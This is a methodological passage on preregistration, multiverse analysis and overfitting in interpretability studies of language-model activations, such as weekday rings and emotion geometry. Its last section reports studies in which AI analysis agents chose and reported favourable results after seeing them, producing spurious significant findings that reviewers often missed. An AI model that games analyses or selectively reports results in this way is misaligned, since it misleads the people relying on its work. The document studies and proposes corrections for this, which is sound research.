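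The weekday results required further choices. Feucht and colleagues expected Monday to count as 1, but swaps between weekday and addition problems worked best when they counted it as 5. When they steered the model along the base-10 waves in a separate experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. The steering also required scaling the waves to ten times their natural size, and worked much better for some prompts than for others. They set the cut-off for the 28 neurons by eye. The case for base-10 addition is therefore stronger for months and hours than for weekdays.

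Hindupur and colleagues show how easily a search for directions can overfit. When Qwen2.5 7B had to name the larger of two numbers, a search with 16 training examples found a direction that worked on all of them but on only 69% of held-out examples. With 128 training examples, the direction for the first number worked on 94% of 400 held-out examples. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction.

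They also had to decide what counts as success. For example, when they edited a prompt comparing 12 with 61, using an activation from a prompt comparing 99 with 61, the model answered 12 rather than the 99 one might expect. The edit had changed which position the model treated as larger, so the researchers counted that outcome as a success. With three numbers, the share of changed answers gave too little signal, so they switched to a measure based on logits. Both decisions are reasonable, but they are forking paths because the researchers made them in response to the results.

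The choice of numbers matters more for their conclusion that the model compares numbers along straight directions. In these experiments, the two numbers always had different first digits and were at least ten apart. A rough sense of size is enough to compare 61 with 12, but comparing 61 with 63 depends on the last digit, where repeating features such as those in the number helix would be most useful. The interventions therefore support straight directions for numbers that are far apart, but don't show how the model compares close ones.

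| Choice | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues | Hindupur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they edited | Starting day or month, at every layer | Last token, mainly layer 18 | Each number's last token, mainly layers 13 to 15 |
| How they found the directions | Circle fitted to labels | Search using the model's answers | The same kind of search, or the first principal component |
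| Number of directions | 2, within the first 5 components | Up to 8 or 16 | 1 for each number |
| Rest of the activation | Replaced with the average | Left in place | Left in place |
| Strength | Target's place on the circle | Exact swap, or waves at 10 times their natural size | Exact swap |
| Measure of success | Difference between two logits | Share of intended answers | Share of intended answers, or logits |

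Analysts can settle these choices on one set of prompts and run the final intervention on another. They also need a control that tests the claimed shape. Editing random directions tests whether the chosen directions matter, but not whether the days form a ring. To test the ring, an analyst could fit the same circular probe to the days in a shuffled order and repeat the edits, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for the number helix. If the shuffled ring worked as well as the real one, the edits would show that the model reads the day from those directions, but they wouldn't be evidence for calendar order.

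## What does preregistration add when anyone can run the model beforehand?

Held-out data and controls protect against selective reporting only if the researcher made the earlier choices without seeing the test results, and readers usually have to take that on trust. A permutation test of the whole search also depends on the researcher's account, because it can repeat only the analyses that the researcher recorded. A preregistration is a dated record of the hypotheses, analyses and decision rules, written before the researcher sees the results. Readers can compare it with what the researcher later published.

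In psychology, the data usually don't exist yet when a researcher registers a study. With a public language model, anyone can download the weights and compute the activations for the names of the seven days of the week in minutes. A registration for such a model shows that a plan existed on a certain date, but it doesn't rule out that someone had already tried the analysis. Several researchers registered predictions about public models in 2026 anyway, and many of their predictions failed.

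### What a registration has to fix

"The model represents weekdays on a ring" is too vague to preregister. If the claim covers any of ten middle layers and any of four pairs of components, it allows 40 tests. If the labels were meaningless and the tests independent, at least one test would show the days in calendar order about 10% of the time. The sample entry below allows only one test, and its thresholds are only illustrations.

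| Choice | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the weekday token, the model arranges the seven days in a closed loop in calendar order |
| Model | The first untuned Gemma model with 5 to 15 billion parameters that Google releases after the date of this entry |
| Layer | One quarter of the way up, rounded to the nearest layer; we will report the layers on either side, but they don't count |
| Token position | The last token of the day's name |
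| Inputs | The 40 attached sentences, each with all seven days, by a colleague who has seen no activations; we will drop none |
| Preprocessing | None, apart from averaging the 40 activations for each day |
| Components | All six dimensions that seven centroids can span |
| Candidate shapes | Closed loop, open arc, no order |
| Statistic | S, the share of the variance between the centroids that a closed loop in calendar order explains |
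| Smallest effect that counts | S of at least 50%, and a Sunday–Monday distance at most twice the average distance between the other neighbours |
| Test and correction | S must be higher than for each of the other 359 circular orders (p = 1/360); one test, so no correction |
| Failure | Missing any of these conditions, whatever the other layers show |
| No verdict | Google releases no such model within a year |

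To compute S, the analyst numbers the days from d = 0 to 6 and predicts the centroids from cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7). A perfect ring in calendar order scores 100%. S always averages exactly one third over all possible orders of the days, because the cosine and sine span two of the six available dimensions.

A high S does not prove that the days form a closed loop. Seven days spaced evenly along a half-circle from Monday to Sunday would score 83%. The rule about distances excludes this case, since Sunday would be 3.9 times as far from Monday as neighbouring days are from each other. An analyst who thought of this rule only after seeing a half-circle might be tempted to leave it out.

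A preregistration also has to state how many conditions must hold. *Before the Choice* (2026) registered four comparisons between a probe and simpler baselines, and required all four to succeed. The probe had to pick the right one of six candidates in both members of a pair of artificial worlds. It did so in 2.0% of 293 pairs, where guessing would give 2.8%. It still beat one baseline, which scored zero, but it did 17 percentage points worse than another that used only the text and the observed choice. If one success had been enough, a probe no better than guessing would have counted as a finding. The paper reports that the hypothesis was not met, and adds that the information could still be present in some other representation.

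### Emotions in six Gemma models

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, registered a much larger set of predictions. The study covers three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), each before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Hollowell followed a method that Sofroniew and colleagues had used on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that 171 emotions were arranged in that model mainly by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and, less strongly, by arousal (calm or excited).

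The inputs were 205,200 short stories written by Claude, each depicting one of the emotions. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all stories, and removed the main directions along which neutral dialogues vary. The principal components of the resulting 171 vectors gave the emotion map.

Hollowell registered a rule that set the layer at two-thirds of the model's depth, rounded to the nearest layer. This gave layers 17, 28 and 31 for the three model sizes. Two-thirds of the smallest model's depth is 17.33, so Hollowell also registered layer 18 as a check. Most measures had a minimum difference that would count, such as 0.15 for a change in a correlation and one percentage point for a share of variance. Hollowell sorted the comparisons into families of eleven, ten and one, and used Holm's correction within each.

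All six models showed the expected pattern. The first component correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.71 to 0.78, and the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.36 to 0.67. The predictions about differences between the models were much less accurate. Hollowell expected the first component to explain a slightly larger share of the variance in larger models, but the share fell from 31.6% to 26.7% in the untuned models and by almost as much in the tuned ones. Hollowell also expected tuning to strengthen the correlation with arousal, but it fell at every size, though by less than the floor.

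The registered check on the layer showed that nearly all of the rise in the correlation with arousal came from rounding 17.33 down to layer 17 for the smallest model, instead of up to 18. At the registered layers, the correlation rose by 0.168 from the smallest to the largest untuned model, which is above the floor but not statistically significant (p = 0.24). With layer 18 for the smallest model, it rose by only 0.012. Without a registered rule, an analyst could have reported the result from either layer.

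Tuning lowered the second component's share of the variance by 0.32 points, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion, so the change is almost certainly real but too small to count under the registered floor. The floor for correlations, however, was stricter than it should have been, because Hollowell had derived it as if the two correlations in each comparison came from separate sets of emotions, although both used the same 45 rated ones. In an unregistered analysis that allowed for this, the average effect of tuning on each of four correlations was distinguishable from zero. Hollowell kept the registered verdicts and labeled the second analysis separately, so readers can see that an effect below the floor may still be real.

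#### What Hollowell knew, and when

Hollowell locked the registration on 20 July 2026, before extracting activations from five of the six models. The results for the sixth, the untuned 27B model, were known from an earlier study. On 25 July, after the extraction, Hollowell settled further details in the code: which tests belonged to each family, how to test for an effect of size and for a change in how reproducibly the emotions cluster, and what to resample in a test of stability across layers. Hollowell had not yet graded any comparison but did have the values for each model. Anyone who knows the values for two models can see roughly how a comparison between them will turn out, so these choices deserve less trust than the ones from 20 July.

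Hollowell's paper makes this easy to judge because it lists the registered items whose reporting departs from the plan, with labels such as "operationalized differently", "reported without a grade" and "not reported". The table gives examples from this list and from a companion list of predictions.

| What Hollowell registered | What Hollowell did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| For the smallest model, layer 18 and "a small ±band" as checks | Reported layer 18 but not the band | Layer 18 removed most of the rise in arousal, so more layers would be informative |
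| A trend across all three sizes | Compared only the smallest and largest, a choice from 25 July | The middle size plays no part in the test |
| Agreement below 0.51 would mean that two models sort emotions into different families | Kept 0.51, and all nine comparisons passed | A floor recomputed from the final data would be 0.54, and the lowest comparison scored 0.53 |
| The gap between the second and third components widens with size | Never turned the prediction into a test | Half of a two-part prediction has no verdict |
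| How many of an emotion's nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer | Computed a variant but didn't report it | Readers have to look in the released files |

With this list, a reader can judge whether a late choice helped the author. It didn't help with the first component's share of the variance. The result contradicted Hollowell's prediction, the middle size fell between the other two, and the difference was about 39 standard errors from zero, so any sensible test would have given the same result.

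The late choice matters more for stability across layers, where two comparisons exceeded their floor in a test whose details were set on 25 July. Hollowell found that without the last layer of the untuned 27B model, one effect disappeared and the other changed sign. Both are therefore weak evidence about the effects of tuning or size.

### A prediction that came out backwards

If you carry an arrow around a closed loop on a curved surface without turning it, it can come back pointing in a different direction. This change is called holonomy, and dividing it by the loop's area gives a measure of the curvature inside. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested whether this curvature is concentrated in the directions that carry meaning in Gemma 2 2B. If it were, analysts could use curvature to find where a model stores meaning.

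Richards took 390 passages from Wikipedia and read the activation at the last token, after layer 12. At each point, Richards drew small loops in three kinds of plane. An active plane contained two sparse-autoencoder features that were both active at that token, a mixed plane contained one active and one inactive feature, and a random plane contained two random directions. Richards then computed the twist from how layer 13 transforms each loop. To compare active and mixed planes fairly, Richards adjusted how far the activation extends into the plane to two fixed values. With three kinds of plane and 390 points, this gave 2,340 measurements.

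Richards registered the prediction that active planes would show more curvature than mixed ones, and set 25% (ln 1.25, or 0.223) as the smallest difference that would count. The registration also listed four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Corroborated | The whole 95% interval lies above 0.223 |
| Falsified | The whole interval lies below 0.223 |
| Inconclusive | The interval contains 0.223 |
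| Undefined | The data don't allow the comparison |

The difference was −0.294, with a 95% interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Active planes had about a quarter less curvature than mixed ones, which falsified the prediction that they would have more.

Under this rule, "falsified" covers both a reversal and a precise finding of no difference. The whole interval lies below zero, which is good evidence that active planes have less curvature. The evidence that the reversal is large enough to matter is weaker, because a reduction would have to reach −0.223 to match the registered threshold and the interval includes values as close to zero as −0.149. Richards had registered no verdict for a reversal, so the direction of the result is a surprise that a new study should test.

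The registration also doesn't establish why active planes have less curvature. Richards built each active plane from the strongest usable pair of features, so the lower curvature could be due to the features' strength rather than their meaning. Mixed planes still contained one active feature, so the comparison was between planes with two active features and planes with one. Adjusting the sizes also moved the centres of the loops away from the activations the model had produced, typically by 11 to 14 times the loop's radius. In a later, unregistered check, a measure of distortion in the procedure for carrying the arrow accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between the planes. A new experiment would have to match the planes on all of these properties.

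Two parts of the plan didn't work. The random planes overlapped too little in size with the others, so the verdict on a third hypothesis, about the order of all three kinds, was "undefined". Richards had also planned to measure how far each loop was from normal activations with a method that needs a sample of activations that varies in all 2,304 directions of the space, but 390 activations can vary in at most 389. Richards used a registered fallback, though a trial run on random numbers would have exposed the problem in advance. Richards had earlier planned the sample size from measurements at the wrong place in the network, but this mistake was found in time. Richards corrected the sample size using only points set aside for pilot work, then froze the design again.

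### Predictions made before downloading the weights

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues registered predictions about public models and networks they trained themselves. They had already found that the trend towards greater overall similarity in larger models could disappear when they corrected the best match across layers for chance. For three more families of language models, they fixed their plans before downloading any new weights, and fixed their numerical forecasts before comparing the new models with vision models.

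For LLaMA-1, the researchers predicted that the correction would lower the trend by at least 0.10, and it fell from 0.68 to −0.85. But with only three model sizes, no p-value for a trend could be below 1/6. For Pythia, they had seven sizes and registered a proper confirmatory test of the same prediction. The trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, so the prediction failed. They didn't run three further tests that depended on that one succeeding.

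Their more detailed forecasts for Pythia did well. They forecast the correction's thresholds from measurements on single models, then used these thresholds and the uncorrected scores to predict which of two models would score higher after the correction. They could make a prediction in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were right. The theory therefore accounts for how the correction works, but the failed prediction shows that the correction doesn't remove the trend in every family.

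The predictions for trained networks were less successful. Under the theory, two common training methods should give representations that differ only by a smooth stretching of distances. This held in an idealised model that met the theory's assumptions. In real image networks, undoing the best-fitting stretch removed only 15% of the remaining mismatch, and Shi and colleagues had specified that less than 20% would falsify the prediction.

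Rules written in advance can also produce false or uninformative results. One registered rule labeled a trend "genuine global loss" even though the trend was still there, and Shi and colleagues report that the label is false as worded. Another rule required conditions that hold almost automatically. In one network experiment, they set the tolerance using pilot networks trained on 100,000 images. None of the 96 pairs of networks trained on independent samples of 25,000 images met it on any measure, so that part of the test was uninformative. They list seven such design errors and twelve deviations from their plans. They also publish the frozen plans and forecasts, except for ten files they are withholding for now, so outsiders can't yet fully check the record.

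### Looking first and registering later

Suppose an analyst privately runs the 384 analyses from the earlier example, finds one accidental ring of weekdays, and registers that layer, token position and pair of components. The registered test is certain to succeed on the same sentences, and new sentences about the same seven days would do little to expose the accident. In an unrelated model, the accident would recur only about once in 360 tries.

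Even honest researchers can know too much about the results before they register. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) tried out a registration protocol for machine learning and pointed out that it is hard to account for earlier exposure to test data, such as using the same dataset for another purpose or reading other people's results on it. For example, anyone who registers a test for a ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B today already knows the answer from Gupta and colleagues.

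A timestamp is the simplest reply to this objection, but it proves only when a document existed. Richards argues that readers can use the public version history to check every claim about the order of events, but that history shows only when each file was added, not whether someone had already run the measurement elsewhere. Shi and colleagues rely partly on file creation times, which anyone with access to the computer can change. A registry that timestamps the document on arrival provides better evidence, though it can't rule out an earlier private run either.

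Preregistration is much stronger when the model doesn't exist yet, as in the sample entry. The analyst has to state the layer as a fraction of the depth, since nobody outside the developer knows how many layers the model will have. The developer's own staff could still examine the model early, and a new model trained on similar text may share accidental features with the old ones. Researchers studying small networks can train their own instead of waiting for a release. Shi and colleagues froze their plan and code before training any of the 4,352 networks in one experiment.

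Claims about many items can be tested on inputs the analyst hasn't seen. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compares two ways of scoring explanations of what neurons do, and openly reports a pilot on 40 neurons. The analysis for an extension to 400 was registered after the pilot, with three possible outcomes worded in advance and no later changes to the exclusions or the scoring. In a design like this, the final test should leave out the pilot items, because the analyst has already seen them.

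Outside replicators can choose models and inputs that the original team never saw. Hollowell's study is partly a replication of this kind, and it shows why the original team needs to specify its exact layer and release its inputs. Sofroniew and colleagues had described their layer only as about two-thirds of the way through the model and hadn't released their stories. Hollowell therefore had to choose a layer and generate new stories, which created new degrees of freedom. Hollowell also had separate sessions of Claude try to refute the graded claims by recomputing them from the released files. They reproduced every number they checked, which is good evidence against calculation errors but doesn't show whether anyone looked at the results before preregistering.

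Failed predictions are indirect evidence that a researcher didn't look at the results first. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) recorded predictions of how well a steering method would work on twelve tasks before running any model. All twelve results came out above the predicted range. Three of the tasks were meant as negative controls, where the method should have had little effect, but two of them scored far higher than predicted. Capitalising a word scored 0.47 against a prediction of at most 0.05, and giving a word's first letter scored 0.63 against at most 0.20. Nobody who had seen these results would have made those predictions. Registered predictions that all succeed don't provide this evidence, so when a model's weights are public, those are the ones that most need testing on a new model or by an outside replicator.

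### The cost to exploration

In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for preregistering studies of language technology to prevent fishing for results and to get more negative results published. They supplied a list of questions and example forms, but warned that preregistration doesn't guarantee good research. Nearly all the researchers in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* saw benefits in preregistration. Four said it leaves less freedom to choose outcomes and measures after seeing the results, and several expected it to make them plan more carefully.

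Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, respond to van Miltenburg and colleagues with a dialogue that argues both sides. They list possible harms, including a bias towards confirmatory research, less risk-taking, and flag-planting, where researchers register an idea mainly to claim it. They also suggest that preregistration could increase publication bias and p-hacking, which it is meant to reduce.

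Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that one major registry lets researchers keep a plan private for four years, and another lets them do so indefinitely. Privacy protects ideas from competitors, but an analyst could also file ten private registrations, each predicting a ring at a different layer, and publish only the one whose prediction came true. They could also quietly drop a project after its prediction failed. Public registration prevents both but reveals the idea early.

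The most serious objection to preregistration in research on shapes is that it can hinder exploration. One participant in the 2023 study was enthusiastic about registration but worried that the protocol couldn't have accommodated one of their own earlier analyses, which had led to important insights about transformers. Engels and colleagues couldn't have registered their discovery either, because they didn't know which concepts their search would turn up. If journals or reviewers treated unregistered work as second-rate, fewer researchers would do that kind of search, and they would find fewer shapes to test.

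Registering only the follow-up avoids most of this drawback. Søgaard and colleagues add that researchers must be free to reclassify a registered study as exploratory. In the Richards study, for example, the clue about distortion came from a check outside the plan. Even a confirmatory study can leave some choices open. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* points out that researchers usually don't have to fix the type of predictive model in advance to get a valid estimate from untouched test data. Similarly, an analyst could register the test for a weekday loop and leave open how to find the best plane in the training data. The analyst would still have to register the shape, because it is the claim under test.

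## What can be learned from running every defensible version of an analysis?

Preregistration commits a researcher to one analysis, but another reasonable analysis might have given a different answer. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) named the method and reanalysed a study that linked women's political views to ovulation and relationship status. Preparing the same data in up to 210 ways produced no consistent pattern.

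Specification curve analysis is a closely related method. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in the paper of that name, list the versions of an analysis that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plot the estimates from smallest to largest with the choices behind each one underneath, and test all the versions jointly. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, revisit one of their examples, a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The curve covers 1,728 versions, and whether the claim holds depends on choices such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms.

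### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Defensible choices can lead experts to opposite conclusions. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team gave a yes-or-no answer to the same nine hypotheses about how particular brain regions respond to gains and losses. No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps.

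For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams said yes, and for each of three others only 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes, so a reader of only one team's paper could easily have got the minority answer. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split.

The teams' maps of brain activity were often more alike than their answers, because much of the disagreement arose when they decided what counted as active. Two analysts with nearly identical weekday centroids could disagree in the same way if one required perfect calendar order and the other accepted a swapped pair. A multiverse analysis should therefore include a score for each version as well as a verdict.

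### A small multiverse for the weekday ring

All the versions have to address the same question. Otherwise, as Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) point out in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, differences between results may come from asking different questions rather than using different methods. Suppose the question is whether a 32-layer model arranges the seven days in calendar order at the weekday token, which means every version must use that token position. The analyst counts a ring as present if the shortest round trip through the seven days' centroids follows the calendar.

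| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Every fourth layer, from 4 to 32 | 8 |
| Inputs | 20 sentence templates with all seven days; 49 arithmetic questions; 700 web excerpts | 3 |
| Rescaling | None; unit length | 2 |
| Components | First two; second and third; all six | 3 |

This gives 8 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 144 combinations. Just before computing the centroids, the analyst could also subtract each template's average over the seven days. This would move all seven centroids by the same amount and leave the shape unchanged, so it would only add duplicates.

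The whole multiverse requires running the model only once on 889 short texts. That run gives the activations at every layer, and the rest is arithmetic on stored numbers. Most sciences lack this advantage. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that a comparable study in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Some studies of activations already come close to a multiverse, such as Kumar and colleagues' study of 4,860 combinations. Others vary a single rule, as Said and colleagues did with their limit on overlap with length.

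#### Reporting the result

Suppose, as an invented example, that the ring appears at all eight layers when the analyst keeps all six components. With the first two components, it appears only up to layer 24. At layers 28 and 32, the first component captures something unrelated to the calendar, so the ring appears in the second and third components instead. The choice of inputs and rescaling makes no difference. The ring appears in 96 of the 144 combinations, or 67%.

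*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding which choice matters most. For each choice, the analyst groups the analyses that differ only in that choice, measures how much the results vary within each group, and averages over the groups. The last column of the table below shows that average divided by the variance of all 144 results, with a ring scored as 1 and no ring as 0.

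| Choice | Groups that differ only in this choice | Groups in which the verdict changes | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 48 | 48 | 100% |
| Layer | 18 | 12 | 56% |
| Inputs | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| Rescaling | 72 | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the effect of the layer depends on the components, and this joint effect is counted in both shares. A common shortcut is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices. Here, a regression that treats the choices as separate would give the layer no influence, because the ring appears in two-thirds of the combinations at every layer. But an analyst who always plots the first two components would lose the ring between layers 24 and 28. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that such regressions often fit real multiverses poorly.

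### What the share can and can't show

The 67% depends on which options the analyst includes, even though the activations stay the same, so it isn't the probability that the ring is real. If the analyst drops the option of plotting the second and third components, the share rises to 87.5%. If they instead add the option of plotting the third and fourth, where the days of a smooth ring appear in the wrong order, it falls to 50%.

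*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that choosing which options to include is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and recommends preregistering them. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of options can matter. One team ran a specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and concluded that any link with well-being was small. Another team disputed some of the choices, ran its own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being.

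The options are rarely equally sensible either, so counting them all equally gives poor choices as much weight as good ones. An example of a poor choice is dropping a first component that carries half of the ring.

A shape can also be real even if it appears in only a small share of the analyses. At the last token of weekday problems, Feucht and colleagues could reliably find a ring only in Llama's later layers, so most analyses in a multiverse covering all layers would show no ring. Reporting the share separately for each layer would reveal this pattern.

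The 144 combinations aren't independent, but a whole-search permutation that uses the share as its score allows for that. Each combination matches exactly one of the 360 circular orders, so the shares for all 360 orders add up to 100%. If calendar order has a share of s, at most 1/s orders can do as well, so

p ≤ 1 / (360 × s).

The calendar order has a share of 67%, so no other order can match it, and the p-value is 1/360. If the ring appeared in only a quarter of the combinations, the p-value would still be at most 4/360, or 1.1%. Even 8 of the 144 combinations would keep it at or below 5%. A ring confined to a few layers can therefore pass a test of the whole multiverse, provided the analyst fixed the list of options beforehand.

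### Estimating an effect or mapping the choices

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about what a multiverse analysis is for. Linde and colleagues distinguish the estimate-centric view that the spread of estimates is meaningful by itself from the specification-centric view that each estimate must be interpreted together with the choices behind it. They cite a review by Modrák (2026) in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses took the estimate-centric approach.

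Both positions go back to the founding papers. Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a joint test of all the versions, while Steegen and colleagues wrote that a multiverse doesn't produce a single value for the strength of the evidence. The dispute intensified after Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) counted significant results across 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science were fragile. Auspurg (2025) replied that many of those specifications were unjustified, and that the results became more stable without them. In their response, Ganslmeier and Vlandas put more emphasis on identifying which choices matter.

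Rohrer and colleagues accept several uses of multiverse analysis but warn against taking it too seriously as a tool for inference. Readers easily mistake the most common result for the most likely one, an "illusion of probability". Rohrer and colleagues also think that the purpose of a multiverse determines which analyses belong in it. A critic who wants to show what a researcher could have reported may include analyses that answer slightly different questions, because researchers do switch between such questions, but someone who wants to answer one question has to leave those analyses out.

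For research on causes, *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends running a multiverse only within causal assumptions that someone is prepared to defend. Applying this rule to three well-known multiverses upheld the verdict of fragility in one, traced the instability in another to unjustified specifications, and reversed the verdict of fragility in the third.

For shapes in activation space, the specification-centric position is more convincing. The invented 67% is not very informative by itself, but an analyst who learns that the ring moves to other components after layer 24 knows where to look next. The permutation test still supports a narrow part of the other position, because it compares calendar order with other orders on the same list and doesn't treat the share as a probability.

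### When AI agents choose the analysis

AI agents can now write and run these analyses, so running a multiverse or searching for a favourable result takes little effort. The experiments so far have mostly used social, health and economic data rather than activations, but agents analysing activations face the same kind of choices.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed, though they explored fewer options than human teams had. For trading volume, 95% of the variance in their estimates came from whether they measured it in dollars or in shares. Comments from AI reviewers hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best method.

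#### Do agents favour the result they expect?

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to be rigorous and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The two sides started with nearly identical results but drifted apart as the agents saw more results, and their choice of which model to report widened the gap. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link.

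This was hard to see in the final reports. AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of them, and at least two of three human experts agreed for 78% of a sample.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) got a different result on the same immigration question. Telling agents to hold an anti-immigration view changed their methods, but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Explicitly telling them to look for supporting results had a much larger effect on one of the two agents, Claude Code. Because it left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, its share of supportive conclusions rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed.

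The difference may come from the set-up. Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick one of 100 models after seeing all the results, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the models their agents ran. A third study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), supports the view that what agents are asked to do matters more than what they are told about a hypothesis's plausibility. It ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but the rate of support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told it was implausible and agents encouraged to hunt for support.

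Even a neutral-sounding request can lead agents to select their results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four recent agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" in simulated data with no real effects. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single test fixed in advance. Some agents corrected for multiple comparisons, but the corrections were inadequate because the agents had chosen which comparisons to count after seeing the data.

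#### Recording and replaying the paths

Agents can log every analysis they try, which human researchers rarely do. Miao and colleagues used such logs to build a reference set of 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, all of which had passed review, for about $100. Their m-value for a reported result is twice the share of these analyses with a result at least as extreme in the same direction. Among results reported by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks from the set. A low m-value means that a result is unusual among the analyses the agents tried, not that it is wrong, since the best analysis may be one that few agents think of.

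Gao and Xiao divided the work among four agents to make it harder to choose analyses by their results. The first agent lists the possible analysis choices in a published paper, the second rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate, the third runs the rest, and the fourth checks the work. They tested ten papers this way for tens of dollars each. The direction of the published effect mostly held up, but its statistical significance often did not.

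Readers also need to see the alternative analyses. In an experiment with 48 people reported in *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw one analysis by an agent rarely thought of specific alternatives. Those who saw several relied less on extreme results.

A log still doesn't show what an agent would have done with different data. For a human analyst, nobody can find out, but an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and compute

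λ = P(agent picks this analysis, given a favourable p-value) / P(agent picks this analysis).

If there is no real effect, the chance of a p-value as low as the reported one, given that the agent picked the analysis, is the reported p-value multiplied by a factor, λ. In one application λ was 2.42, meaning the agent was 2.42 times as likely to pick its analysis when the result was significant. A reported p-value of 0.03 would then become 0.073. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

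To test a weekday ring, an analyst could shuffle the day names in a file of saved activations, give the file to a fresh copy of the agent with the same instructions, and record the best ring it reports. Random subsets of sentences wouldn't help much, because they all contain the same seven days. Repeating the shuffled test for all 359 other orders would cost about $600 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid. The agent must not have access to the model itself, or it could recompute the activations and discover the real labels. The test would also catch an agent that reports a ring only because it has read about one. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents similarly recalled a published result instead of analysing the data.
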